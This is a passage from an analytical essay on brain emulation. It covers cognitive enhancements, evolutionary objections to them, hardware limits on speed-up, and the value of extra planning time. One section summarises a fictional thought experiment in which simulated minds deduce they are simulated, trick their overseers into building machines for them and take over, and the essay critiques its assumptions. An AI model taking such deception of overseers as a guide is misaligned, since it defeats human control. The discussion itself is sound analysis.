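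The rats learned only roughly where a lamp was from the detectors, which is far less information than a picture provides. Richer signals have reached human brains, but mostly to restore a lost sense. *Neuroprosthetics*, a 2023 review, describes implants that gave paralysed people sensations of touch at particular places on the body. Other implants have let blind people perceive shapes, motion and letters, according to *A novel interface for cortical columnar neuromodulation with multipoint infrared neural stimulation* (2024).

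### A sense for computer code

Sotala reports a much more ambitious proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex" that would perceive programs as the visual cortex perceives objects. Much of vision is finding what stays the same while appearances change. A blue cup looks blue in yellow lamplight and at noon, although quite different light reaches the eye. Similarly, two programs can look quite different on the page but do the same thing. One might calculate the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) by calling itself to find the two previous numbers, and another might add the last two numbers in a loop. Someone with a codic cortex would see at once that the programs are equivalent.

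Such a sense could never be perfect, because no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same thing. This follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A codic cortex would have to rely on good guesses that are sometimes wrong, just as human vision is sometimes fooled by optical illusions.

The infrared rats suggest one way to build a codic cortex. Ordinary software could extract useful features from a program and send them to spare simulated cortex, and the emulation could then practise using them. However, the animals in these experiments were probably using the new signals for tasks their brains could already do, such as comparing two types of receptor or turning towards the side with the stronger signal. No animal's senses have had to recognise an algorithm, and nobody knows which features of a program the software should send. The emulation could also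 have the same software print its findings on a virtual screen, which requires no editing of the emulation. A codic cortex would therefore be worth building only if it were much faster than reading.

### Memory

Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about. Sotala suggests that additional parallel hardware might work like a larger working memory, letting a digital mind pursue more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. But more hardware alone could only run an emulation faster or run more copies of it, and an emulation that can keep seven digits in mind would still keep seven. Raising that number would require enlarging or retuning the circuits that hold the digits, which nobody knows how to do.

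Exact recall is easier to provide, at least in a crude form. Operators could record everything the emulation saw and heard, and let it search the recording on a virtual screen. If the emulation also wanted to know what it had been thinking on a particular day, they could restart a copy saved that day and ask it. At djbinder's estimated running costs, a ten-minute conversation with that copy would cost about $3,000 to $13,000.

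For the recording to feel like remembering, the store would have to connect to the brain. It would need to detect which patterns of activity to save, detect when the brain was trying to recall one, and play it back in a form the rest of the brain could use. The nearest equivalent for biological brains is the hippocampal prosthesis. The hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain, helps to turn experiences into lasting memories, and signals pass through it from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. The prosthesis records activity in CA3, uses a mathematical model to predict how CA1 should respond, and imposes that response with electrical pulses.

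This works well in rats. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in which researchers chemically damaged the link between the two areas. The rats then succeeded on under half of the trials of a memory task without the prosthesis, and on over 90 percent with it. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) reports that healthy rats can improve too. These rats had to remember for up to a minute which of two levers they had just pressed, and then press the other one. They did better if the pulses copied the activity that usually went with success. The same pulses delivered three seconds later made no difference, and pulses from a scrambled model sometimes made the rats perform worse. An attached store would presumably have to be just as exact in what it played back and when.

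Results in people are more mixed. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues used this kind of model to write predicted activity into patients' hippocampi, whatever the patients were trying to remember. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attempt to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things. The fourteen subjects had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded each person's neurons during 150 rounds of a picture-matching task and derived a fixed four-second pattern of pulses for each of five categories: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They then stimulated the hippocampus with the matching pattern while the person looked at a picture, and later tested whether the person recognised the picture.

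Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received pulses on both sides of the brain, the figures were 37.9 percent and more than four to one. Seven of the fourteen patients had intact memories, and they accounted for hardly any of the improvements. Roeder and colleagues also acknowledge that their patterns represented the categories with low accuracy. The trial is decent evidence that stimulation can partly repair a poor memory, but it gives little reason to expect improvement in a good one. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a May 2026 review, still calls memory prostheses "largely exploratory".

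The electrodes in these trials reach a tiny sample of the hippocampus, whereas a program could read and set every neuron in an emulated hippocampus. Someone would still have to work out what the activity meant.

Another approach is to change the learning rule $h$, or its settings, so that the brain learns more readily. In 1999 Tang and colleagues engineered mice to make extra NR2B, a component of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen. These "Doogie" mice learned and remembered better than ordinary mice. They were also more sensitive to pain, a side effect that Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) mention in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. In an emulation, engineers could make the corresponding edit by changing a single number, and could restrict it to any cells they chose. That restriction might not prevent the side effect, because Tang's group had already limited the extra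 NR2B mostly to the forebrain and the mice were still more sensitive to pain.

### Moving a skill between minds

Sotala imagines digital minds that package their skills as modules and share them, so that once one mind has mastered something, the others need not learn it. Copying a whole mind is much easier than copying one skill, because nobody has to know which connections do what. To copy only a mind's knowledge of French, someone would have to identify the connections that store it.

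The most promising case is a pair of copies that started from the same saved state, with connection strengths $W_0$. Copy A then spends a year learning the violin while copy B studies chemistry. One could try to give B the violin by adding A's changes to B's own:

$$W_B' = W_B + (W_A - W_0)$$

The term in brackets includes every change A went through that year, including those from making new friends and perhaps from coming to dislike the violin teacher. Some of the same connections will also have changed in B as it learned chemistry, and the sum of two useful changes may not be useful. The method therefore gets less reliable the longer the copies live apart. It can't be applied to emulations of two different people, because no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other, so there are no matching connections to add the changes to.

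The 2013 rat paper takes its title from an experiment that sounds like a transfer of skill. A well-trained "donor" rat and a less experienced "recipient" did the lever task at the same time in separate chambers. The recipient knew to press the opposite lever but had never waited more than about three seconds before choosing. When the donor's hippocampus produced a pattern that predicted success, the equipment sent pulses copying that pattern to the recipient's hippocampus. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds before choosing. Deadwyler and colleagues report that the pulses improved the recipients' performance.

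The recipient rats already had the skill, so the transferred pattern only helped them remember one fact, left or right, for a few seconds. It's still interesting that a pattern from one brain was of any use in another. Perhaps rats represent the two levers in similar ways, or perhaps well-timed pulses make any memory a little stronger. Neither mechanism would do much to transfer a complex skill such as playing the violin.

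Operators who wanted a violinist would usually copy an emulation that already played. Transferring skills would become valuable when one mind needs several kinds of expertise, for example, to notice that a problem in chemistry has the same form as one in economics.

### Reasoning

The simplest proposal for better reasoning is a bigger brain. Bostrom and colleagues, citing analyses from 2005 and 2009, put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in people at about 0.4. Later work has tended to find weaker correlations. Even at 0.4, brain size accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in ability ($0.4^2 = 0.16$). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, and so larger than five in six people's, would on average score 6 IQ points above average.

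A correlation among people who grew up with their brains is also weak evidence about the effect of adding neurons to an adult. A child's brain connects its neurons over many years of growth and experience. New simulated neurons with no connections would do nothing, and with random connections they might only add noise, so the emulation would probably need a long period of learning before it benefited. Bostrom and colleagues suggest prolonging brain growth in infancy instead. For an emulation, that would require modelling how a brain develops, which is a different and possibly harder project than copying an adult brain.

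Better algorithms might achieve more than extra neurons. Sotala cites a report by advisers to the US president on a standard problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But programmers knew exactly what answer those algorithms had to produce, and nobody knows exactly what a patch of cortex has to produce. An emulation with a planning problem could also run the 2003 software, as any human planner can. Replacing part of its brain with a better algorithm would help only with the thinking it can't hand over to a program, which is the kind people understand least.

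Sotala puts more hope in new mental modules, which would add to the specialised ones that people already seem to have. A specialised module can beat general reasoning because it uses regularities in its subject to skip most of the possible answers. Besides the sense for code, Sotala suggests a module for communication that would predict how listeners with very different concepts might understand a sentence, then add the caveats needed to rule out wrong readings. Sotala expects the biggest effect from improving a module that designs other modules.

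These are ideas for what a module might do, without a design for any of them. The experiments with monkeys and rats don't show how to design one, because they gave existing circuits new input, while a new module would have to do something that no existing circuit does.

An emulation might also try to remove biases. People often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. For example, they may estimate how much a company will grow in the next five years by thinking of how fast it has grown so far. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could edit such shortcuts. Some biases, including overconfidence, are weaker in people who score higher on intelligence tests, so these biases may come partly from limited mental capacity. In that case, an emulation that removed a shortcut without adding capacity might become slower at everything and only slightly more accurate.

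Fatigue looks like the easiest target, since operators can already get round it by restarting a rested copy. That works badly for long projects, because each fresh copy has to catch up on what the last one learned, so an edit that kept a single copy alert would be useful. Evidence from stimulants is only partly encouraging. Caffeine and modafinil help people stay awake. Methylphenidate and amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, can help people concentrate for longer, but with less of the relaxed, wandering thought in which a person notices their surroundings. That might suit someone checking accounts better than someone who needs a new idea.

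Removing the feeling of tiredness would not remove the need for sleep. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sleep has important but poorly understood functions besides saving energy. A simulated brain would not need sleep to repair its cells unless its programmers had simulated the damage. But if sleep also sorts and stabilises memories, the need for it is part of how the brain learns, and a faithful copy would inherit it. An emulation that stayed alert for a subjective month might then remember very little of it.

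### Why evolution has not already done it

One general reason to be suspicious of all these upgrades is that evolution should already have produced any that were safe and needed few resources. Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996) states this as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. Gwern's essay *The Algernon Argument* (2010) develops the idea, focusing on drugs that people take to think better.

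The rule allows for enhancements that are complicated or minor, or whose drawbacks matter less now than they did for our ancestors. Bostrom and colleagues turn it into a question about any proposed enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? They consider an enhancement safer to pursue if there is a good answer, and advise great caution if there isn't. Most of their answers concern human bodies, so each needs to be rechecked for software.

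| Why evolution might have missed an improvement | In a living brain | In an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | the brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns | no food needed, but more neurons need more chips |
| Skull size | a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal | no such limit |
| Materials | cells cannot make silicon chips | any program can be attached |
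| Time | a gene that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population | an edit spreads as fast as operators can copy it |
| Dead ends | every step on the way has to be useful in itself | designers can make several changes at once |
| Changed demands | attention evolved partly to watch for predators | nothing is hunting the emulation |

Skull size is the only one of these limits that software removes completely. Energy use would rise. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so an emulation running on as many of them as djbinder estimates would use 7 to 28 megawatts, hundreds of thousands of times the roughly 20 watts used by a living brain. The exception still holds, but only because operators can buy electricity, whereas a hunter-gatherer whose brain needed more energy might have starved.

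Bostrom and colleagues attach a condition to the argument from materials. Even if evolution lacked a particular tool, one has to ask whether it could have got the same result in another way. Evolution could not have attached a hard disk to a brain, but it could presumably have made memory more exact, and it didn't. Perhaps exact memories use too much energy, in which case the disk is a good idea. But forgetting details may help people see what different experiences have in common, and then an emulation that recalled everything might generalise less well. A store that the emulation consults only when it chooses to would be safer than one that feeds its memory all the time.

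Evolution can get stuck when the intermediate steps toward an improvement are harmful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix, which may survive because a slightly smaller one is more prone to infection, preventing evolution from shrinking it gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. Similarly, a designer who understood the brain could make several changes at once that would be harmful separately but useful together. But an emulation that tries random edits and keeps those that help will get stuck in the same places evolution did.

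Evolution's slowness also gives experimenters less of an advantage than it seems to. There are probably many small improvements it has not had time to spread, but experimenters would find them hard to detect too. Confirming an edit that raised ability by 0.1 percent would take a hundred times as many test runs as confirming one that raised it by 1 percent.

Changed demands may be the most useful of the exceptions. Literacy and formal mathematics are so recent that evolution has hardly selected for them, and Bostrom and colleagues think that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both, perhaps by taking cortex from smell or from navigating by landmarks. An emulation in a virtual office could do without much of either. It might also avoid some side effects of enhancement. Gwern's bibliography lists a report on a family in which a mutation in one gene, RIMS1, was associated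 with both enhanced cognition and a retinal disease. The disease would not matter to an emulation that saw through a camera, provided the harm was confined to the eye.

The objection is strongest against the edits that are easiest to make. Turning a global setting up or down, as with the Doogie mice, is a change that mutations make all the time, so it has very likely occurred during evolution and probably has a drawback, even if nobody has noticed it yet. Mutations can't add a database or a sense for code, so the absence of these features in evolved brains isn't evidence that they would be harmful, but somebody would have to design them.

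People also differ greatly in ability, and the most able seem to suffer no obvious harm from it. Evolution has therefore left most people room for improvement, and an emulation of an average person could in principle come to reason as well as the best humans without breaking Yudkowsky's rule. Operators could get the same result more easily by scanning someone very able in the first place.

### Where evidence from living brains runs out

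Every result so far comes from brains near the normal range for their species. The correlation with brain size covers only the sizes that people have, so it doesn't show what a brain with twice as many neurons would be like. No one has tested many augmentations together, either. A rat coped well with infrared signals and whiskers at the same time, but a brain with three new senses, an attached memory and a retuned learning rule might not, even if each change had worked separately.

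Animal experiments can make augmentation look either harder or easier than it would be in software. Electrodes damage tissue and reach few cells, and viruses infect only some of their targets, so a program with complete access to simulated neurons might do better. But the rats that learned to use infrared had complete living brains, including any parts scientists have not yet discovered. People building an emulation might leave out some of those parts because the copy seemed to behave normally without them, and might notice the omission only when the copy had to adapt to something new.

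For that reason, the infrared experiment would be a good test of the first rodent emulations. Researchers could connect four virtual infrared detectors to the touch area of an emulated rat's brain and compare how long it takes to learn with the 3.8 days that living rats needed. If it never learned, they would have good reason to doubt that the emulation reproduced the brain's plasticity accurately, and to postpone any upgrade to a human emulation that relied on the brain adapting to it.

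## Subjective time and the limits on speed

Running an emulation faster leaves its brain data unchanged, so no one has to work out what to edit, which is the main difficulty with upgrading perception, memory or reasoning. Speed depends mostly on hardware, for which the evidence is better. Engineers have measured how fast computers can run networks of model neurons, and researchers can estimate what a human brain would need.

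### The speed-up factor

For one running emulation,

$$t_{\text{subjective}} = s \times t_{\text{wall}}$$

where $s$ is the speed-up factor. At $s = 1{,}000$, a year's thinking takes about 8.8 hours, so an emulation that starts at nine in the morning finishes its year before six in the evening. Small advantages also add up. As Sotala points out, a mind that runs only 10 percent faster gains more than a month every year.

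| Speed-up factor | Subjective time in one day | Wall-clock time for a subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 minutes | 100 years |
| 1.1 | 26 hours | 332 days |
| 5 | 5 days | 73 days |
| 20 | 20 days | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |

If the operators vary the speed, total subjective time is the sum over all periods. Eight hours at $s = 5$ followed by a sixteen-hour pause gives 40 subjective hours.

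An emulation can also run slower than a person, with $s$ below 1. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* cites Hanson's estimate of how slowly an emulation might usefully run, based on the relative costs of processors and memory. The middle figure is one ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, an emulation started at the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year by now.

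Subjective time measures the amount of thinking, not its quality. An emulation running at $s = 1{,}000$ is no cleverer than the person it was copied from, and it reaches the same conclusions and makes the same mistakes sooner.

### Speed and copies

A thousand copies running for a day use as much computing as one copy running for a thousand days at the same speed, but they can't do the same work. The thousand copies could proofread a small library by evening, but if they all started learning Chinese that morning, each would still be a beginner at the end of the day.

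What matters is how much of a task has to happen in order. Suppose a task needs $W$ days of work at human speed, and its longest chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, takes $D$ days. Then $N$ copies at speed $s$ need at least

$$T \geq \max\left(\frac{W}{N s},\ \frac{D}{s}\right)$$

If $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 200$, a thousand copies running at human speed need at least 200 days, and five copies could in principle finish just as quickly. One emulation at $s = 1{,}000$ needs one day.

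Scientists who simulate brain tissue already have this problem. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, note that running many simulations at once often doesn't help, because a researcher needs the result of one simulation to think of the next.

Copies are much easier to obtain than speed, though, because a thousand copies can run on a thousand machines of a kind that already works. A machine that runs one emulation at $s = 1{,}000$ may be impossible to build.

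### Computing and memory

The computing power an emulation needs to run in real time ($s = 1$) depends on how much detail it has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the likely range at $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ operations a second. According to AI Impacts, the bottom of the range is for a network of spiking neurons, $10^{22}$ is for a detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and the top is for a model that also tracks their metabolism. An emulation that needed the top figure would be too slow to be useful on present machines. Zanichelli and colleagues give the theoretical peak of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips as about $10^{20}$ operations a second, and at that rate such an emulation would take about 270 years to run one subjective day.

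The roadmap also underestimated prices. It suggested that a million dollars might buy $10^{18}$ operations a second by 2019. The supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.7 times that speed in 2024, but machines of its class cost about $600 million.

The most detailed recent calculation is djbinder's, which starts from an intermediate level of detail that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed. At this level, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse weakens and recovers with use. Running such an emulation in real time takes $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, 98 percent of them for synapses. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips.

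Most of that arithmetic is unnecessary. The program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron sends only a few pulses in that time. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives. djbinder expects this to cut the total work by a factor of 10 to 50.

Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because the machine has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. An emulation that learns might need 32 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, or 5.4 petabytes, which would fill about 68,000 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. djbinder reaches the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips by storing some numbers less precisely and, for the lower figures, deleting the weakest synapses, perhaps as many as 90 percent of them. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after that, and in a copy of a particular person, the deletions might erase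 some of that person's memories.

A machine with enough memory would have computing power to spare, so the first few-fold increase in speed would cost almost nothing. At djbinder's central price of $40,000 an hour, a subjective year would cost about $350 million at $s = 1$ but only $70 million at $s = 5$ on the same chips. Further increases in speed would cost more. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) assumes that a faster emulation needs proportionally more computing. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects cost to be proportional to speed, up to at least a million times human speed. If so, an emulation at $s = 1{,}000$ would cost 1,000 times as much per hour as one at $s = 1$, but each thought would cost the same.

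### Measured speeds

No one has measured the speed of a human emulation, but there are measurements for simpler networks.

| Network | Model neurons | Hardware | Measured $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex | about 100,000 | 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 20 |
| The same patch, scaled down | fewer | one wafer of analogue circuits | 10,000 |
| Human-sized cerebellum | 68 billion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 1/578 |
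| Human-sized brain with guessed wiring | 86 billion | about 14,000 graphics chips | 1/65 to 1/119 |

The patch of cortex is a standard benchmark published in 2014. It has about a billion synapses. At first, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. According to Senk and colleagues, engineers reached real time in 2019 and $s = 20$ in 2023.

An emulation would be harder to speed up than this benchmark, even at the same size. The benchmark's connections are random, so a simulator can regenerate them as needed, and one of the fast systems saved memory this way. An emulation's connections record what one person has learned, so the machine has to store them all. An emulation would also need to keep learning, which the benchmark doesn't do. Senk and colleagues warn that long-term plasticity slows any model, and that even the best simulators can't yet handle it in larger networks.

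Special-purpose chips may make emulations faster. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted a fruit fly's whole-brain connectome onto 12 chips designed for pulsing networks. Their version ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, especially when few neurons were active. Calculating $s$ would require comparing the simulation's speed with a living fly's. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and the two human-sized networks in the table suggest that size is the main obstacle to speed.

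### Why adding chips stops helping

Amdahl's law gives the benefit of dividing a computation among $n$ processors when a fraction $f$ of the work can be divided:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 minutes, and 99 minutes of that work can be divided among many processors. A thousand processors would finish the divisible part in about six seconds, but the rest would still take one minute. The whole job would take about 1.1 minutes, a speed-up of 91. Even with unlimited processors it would take one minute, so the speed-up can never exceed 100.

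This speed-up is relative to a single processor, not a living brain. If one processor ran an emulation at a ten-thousandth of human speed, a hundredfold speed-up would only bring it to a hundredth.

A common reply, which Sotala attributes to Gustafson, is that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the work that can be split among processors grows and the serial work doesn't. This works for weather forecasting, where extra processors allow a finer grid. However, an emulation of a particular brain has a fixed size. Extra processors could run more copies or add more detail, but neither would raise $s$.

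Brains suit parallel computing very well, since all the neurons work at once. The serial part comes mainly from communication between chips. The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and before each new step the chips have to exchange the pulses from the previous one. An emulation running $s$ times as fast as a brain has $100/s$ microseconds for each step.

With 20,000 chips, each has to simulate 4.3 million neurons, and djbinder calculates that updating them takes about 11 microseconds per step. At $s = 5$, a step can last at most 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for synapses and communication. At $s = 10$, a step can last at most 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron updates. djbinder therefore puts the highest attainable speed at about $s = 5$.

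More chips would shorten the 11 microseconds, so this limit partly reflects the choice of 20,000. If the rest of the step takes a fixed time $d$, in microseconds, then

$$s = \frac{100}{11 \times \frac{20{,}000}{n} + d}$$

| Chips | $s$ if $d = 9$ | $s$ if $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 48 |
| no limit | 11 | 100 |

Ten times as many chips raise the speed nearly sixfold if communication is fast, but only double it if communication is slow. The values of $d$ are illustrative, but the shorter one is close to what good equipment can do. Senk and colleagues give a delay of about half a microsecond for a modern network link and five microseconds for an older one. They also found a delay inside graphics chips, where one leading simulator has to start four operations per step, each with a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds. This limits the simulator to about $s = 10$,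 whatever the size of the network it simulates.

Better engineering could overcome some of these limits. In a living brain, pulses take several milliseconds to travel between distant regions, so chips that simulate distant regions don't have to exchange messages at every step. But engineers would have to put closely connected neurons on the same chip or neighbouring ones, which is difficult in a brain with so many long connections.

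Physics allows much higher speeds than present machines reach. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, and light travels three million times faster. At a million times human speed, a millisecond of brain time lasts a nanosecond, in which light covers 30 centimetres, about twice the length of a brain. Hanson's fastest emulations would therefore need hardware not much bigger than a head. A signal takes half a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall by optical fibre.

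### Waiting for the world

A fast emulation still has to wait for everything that happens outside it. Suppose a scientist spends a day planning an experiment that then takes a day to run. An emulation at $s = 1{,}000$ does the planning in a minute and a half, but the experiment takes the same day, so the work goes only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with the experiment as the serial part. Unless the operators pause the emulation, it has to wait 2.7 subjective years for the result.

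Ordinary computers would also be frustrating. At $s = 1{,}000$, a three-gigahertz processor would seem to run at three megahertz, like a home computer of the early 1980s, and a one-minute program would seem to take about 17 hours. Hanson expected in 1994 that fast uploads would therefore use computers less.

At $s = 1{,}000$, a robot arm that takes half a second to reach for a cup would seem to take about eight minutes. Smaller bodies can move faster, and Hanson calculated in 1994 that a body about 7 millimetres tall could keep up with a mind at 260 times human speed. *The Age of Em* estimates that a body for $s = 1{,}000$ would be about a millimetre tall. It might be able to assemble tiny parts, but it would be too small to move furniture.

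Distance matters more at high speed. A conversation in virtual reality feels natural if a signal can travel there and back within a person's reaction time, about a tenth of a second. With $c$ for the speed of light, the greatest distance is

$$\frac{c \times 0.1 \text{ s}}{2s}$$

At $s = 1$ this is 15,000 km, most of the way to the far side of the Earth. At $s = 1{,}000$ it is 15 km, the figure Hanson gives, and at $s = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is 15 metres. Two emulations in London and New York could therefore work closely together at human speed, but at 1,000 times human speed their communication would be more like exchanging letters.

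Hanson concluded in 1994 that very fast uploads might not repay the cost of their hardware at first. Their colleagues and the physical processes they managed would still run at human speed, and people learn most jobs by watching and working with others. These delays would do little to slow mathematics, programming or planning, including planning to cause harm, because such work needs little from other people or the physical world.

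### Loneliness, boredom and ageing

Hanson also thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. High speed could isolate even an emulation with a good connection. At $s = 1{,}000$, an emulation listening to an operator who speaks 150 words a minute would hear one word every seven subjective minutes. In practice they would have to write to each other, and if the operator took an hour to reply, the emulation would wait six subjective weeks.

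Evidence from people covers only the mildest version of this. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that people deprived of sensation or movement develop functional deficits, which is one argument for giving an emulation a body and surroundings. The Mars500 experiment confined six volunteers in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. All six completed it, although some had trouble with sleep or mood. They had one another for company and knew when they would get out. An emulation at $s = 1{,}000$ would live through 520 days in about twelve and a half hours.

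Operators could run several fast emulations at the same speed so that they can keep each other company, though this would multiply the cost by the number of emulations. They could also pause an emulation when it has nothing to do, or slow it down for conversations. Most of the loneliness is avoidable if the operators, or the emulation itself, can change $s$ at will. Loneliness would be hardest to avoid for an emulation that had to think alone for years without stopping.

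Restarting from a rested saved state deals with boredom as it does with fatigue, but only for short tasks.

Mental ageing may limit how much subjective time an emulation can remain useful, even with company and rest. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to particular surroundings, become less flexible with experience. Hanson expects emulations to retire within a few subjective centuries because they can no longer compete with younger ones. In 1994, Hanson suggested that uploads might go mad in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years.

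These figures are guesses, since nobody has lived much beyond 120. Older people tend to learn new things more slowly, but some of that comes from ageing cells, which an emulation need not copy. If the rest comes from a lifetime of habits and memories, a faithful emulation would have the same problem. Studies of people can't easily separate the two causes, because people's cells age as they gain experience.

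The limit would matter only for fast emulations. At $s = 5$, 300 subjective years take 60 calendar years, so the operators would have decades to notice that the emulation was becoming rigid. At $s = 1{,}000$, the same 300 years take about 110 days. Operators could then restore an earlier saved state, but they would lose what the emulation had learned since, which had made the long run worthwhile.

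### What speeds to expect

The evidence supports speeds for an early human emulation from well below human to a few times human. The low end comes from measurements of the two human-sized networks, which ran dozens to hundreds of times slower than real time, using simpler neurons than an emulation would probably need. The high end, about five times human speed, is djbinder's calculation. According to djbinder, its biggest unknown is how much time thousands of graphics chips would lose passing pulses to one another.

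Hardware will have improved by the time anyone needs it for a human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years the computing power of chips has roughly tripled, while the data capacity of the links between them has grown by a factor of only 1.4. Schons expects a human emulation in about twenty years. If those rates held until then, chips would be some 59,000 times more powerful and links would have 29 times the capacity. If emulation speed kept pace with link capacity, $s$ would rise from 5 to about 145. This extrapolation is optimistic because the delay on a link may not shrink as fast as its capacity grows.

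Senk and colleagues think $s = 100$ is plausible for their patch of cortex on specialised hardware. For a whole brain, any speed of 1,000 or more is an assumption. Hanson assumes a typical speed of 1,000 in an established economy of emulations, after a period of rising speeds. The analogue wafer runs neuron-like circuits at 10,000 times biological speed, but its network is smaller than that of a square millimetre of cortex. Arguments that rely on such speeds may be right about later emulations, but they don't apply to the first one.

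The first emulation could be fast if hardware were ready long before the neuroscience. In Sandberg's 2014 model, whose inputs are largely his own guesses, computing power is the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios. In those scenarios, the first emulation uses all the computing power its builders can afford. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, the spare computing power is usually less than a thousand times what one emulation needs, but occasionally billions of times, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases. The spare computing power would be enough to run many copies at ordinary speed, but it could run one very fast emulation only if engineers had also solved the problem of delays between chips.

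## What more time to plan is worth

If engineers overcame those delays, a fast emulation would mainly gain time to plan. Planning means searching through possible actions and their results before acting. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes it as exploring a decision tree, in which each action branches into possible replies and each reply into further actions. Nobody can yet measure how well an emulation plans, so the evidence comes from people who had more or less time to think, most of whom were playing chess.

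Extra time helps a planner in four ways. The planner can search deeper, like a chess player who looks five moves ahead instead of four. It can also study before a problem arises, correct mistakes in a finished plan, and respond to an event before other people have had time to act. A distant deadline is enough for the first three, but a planner can count on responding first only if it is faster than the people around it.

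### How much further a planner can see

A planner who considers $b$ options at each step has to examine about $b^d$ sequences to see $d$ steps ahead. Thinking $s$ times as long therefore adds only

$$\Delta d = \frac{\ln s}{\ln b}$$

steps. The complex chess positions that Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, showed to players had 40 legal moves on average. A player who examined all of them at every step would see about 1.2 moves further after thinking a hundred times as long, counting each side's move separately. A player who knew enough to consider only three would see 4.2 moves further.

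Knowing which options to ignore can help a planner more than any plausible speed-up. With time to consider about a million sequences of steps, a planner who considers four options at each step can look ten steps ahead, while one who considers two can look twenty steps ahead. The first planner would need a million times as long to look as far ahead as the second. Real planners don't consider the same number of options at every step, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it explains why having many times as long to plan adds so few steps.

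### Thought experiments about fast minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. In his examples, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Both examples assume that thinking is the slow part of the work. Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects, because the physical world would be too slow for it.

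It's debatable whether speed alone is enough for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes his general definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. A fast but ordinary mind would do that only where thinking for longer leads to much better answers, or where being early is an advantage. The writer Vernor Vinge raised this problem in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

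Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) vividly illustrates the advantage of thinking faster. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flash in a pattern. Over many years, people work out that they live in a simulation and that the flashes are a message from the beings who run it, for whom hardly any time has passed. The people infer the physics of the outside world from very little data, then trick the beings into building tiny machines for them, and take over.

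The simulated people in the story have advantages besides speed. They are a whole civilisation, far cleverer than ours on average, and they cooperate in secret for generations. A single fast emulation would have none of these advantages. The story also assumes that a few images contain enough information to reveal another world's physics, and that the beings outside will carry out instructions whose purpose they don't understand.

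Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* (2012) starts from a room in the *Dragon Ball* cartoons where a year passes for each day outside, which makes $s$ about 365. Gwern finds surprisingly few good uses for it, because someone who spends a year inside ages a year and is cut off from colleagues, laboratories and new information. Gwern argues that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing something like this chamber, whereas an emulation needn't age and could stay connected to a library. This answers some of the doubts well, but it assumes that the hardware can sustain the speed and that the emulation has colleagues who think as fast as it does.

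### What chess players gain from time

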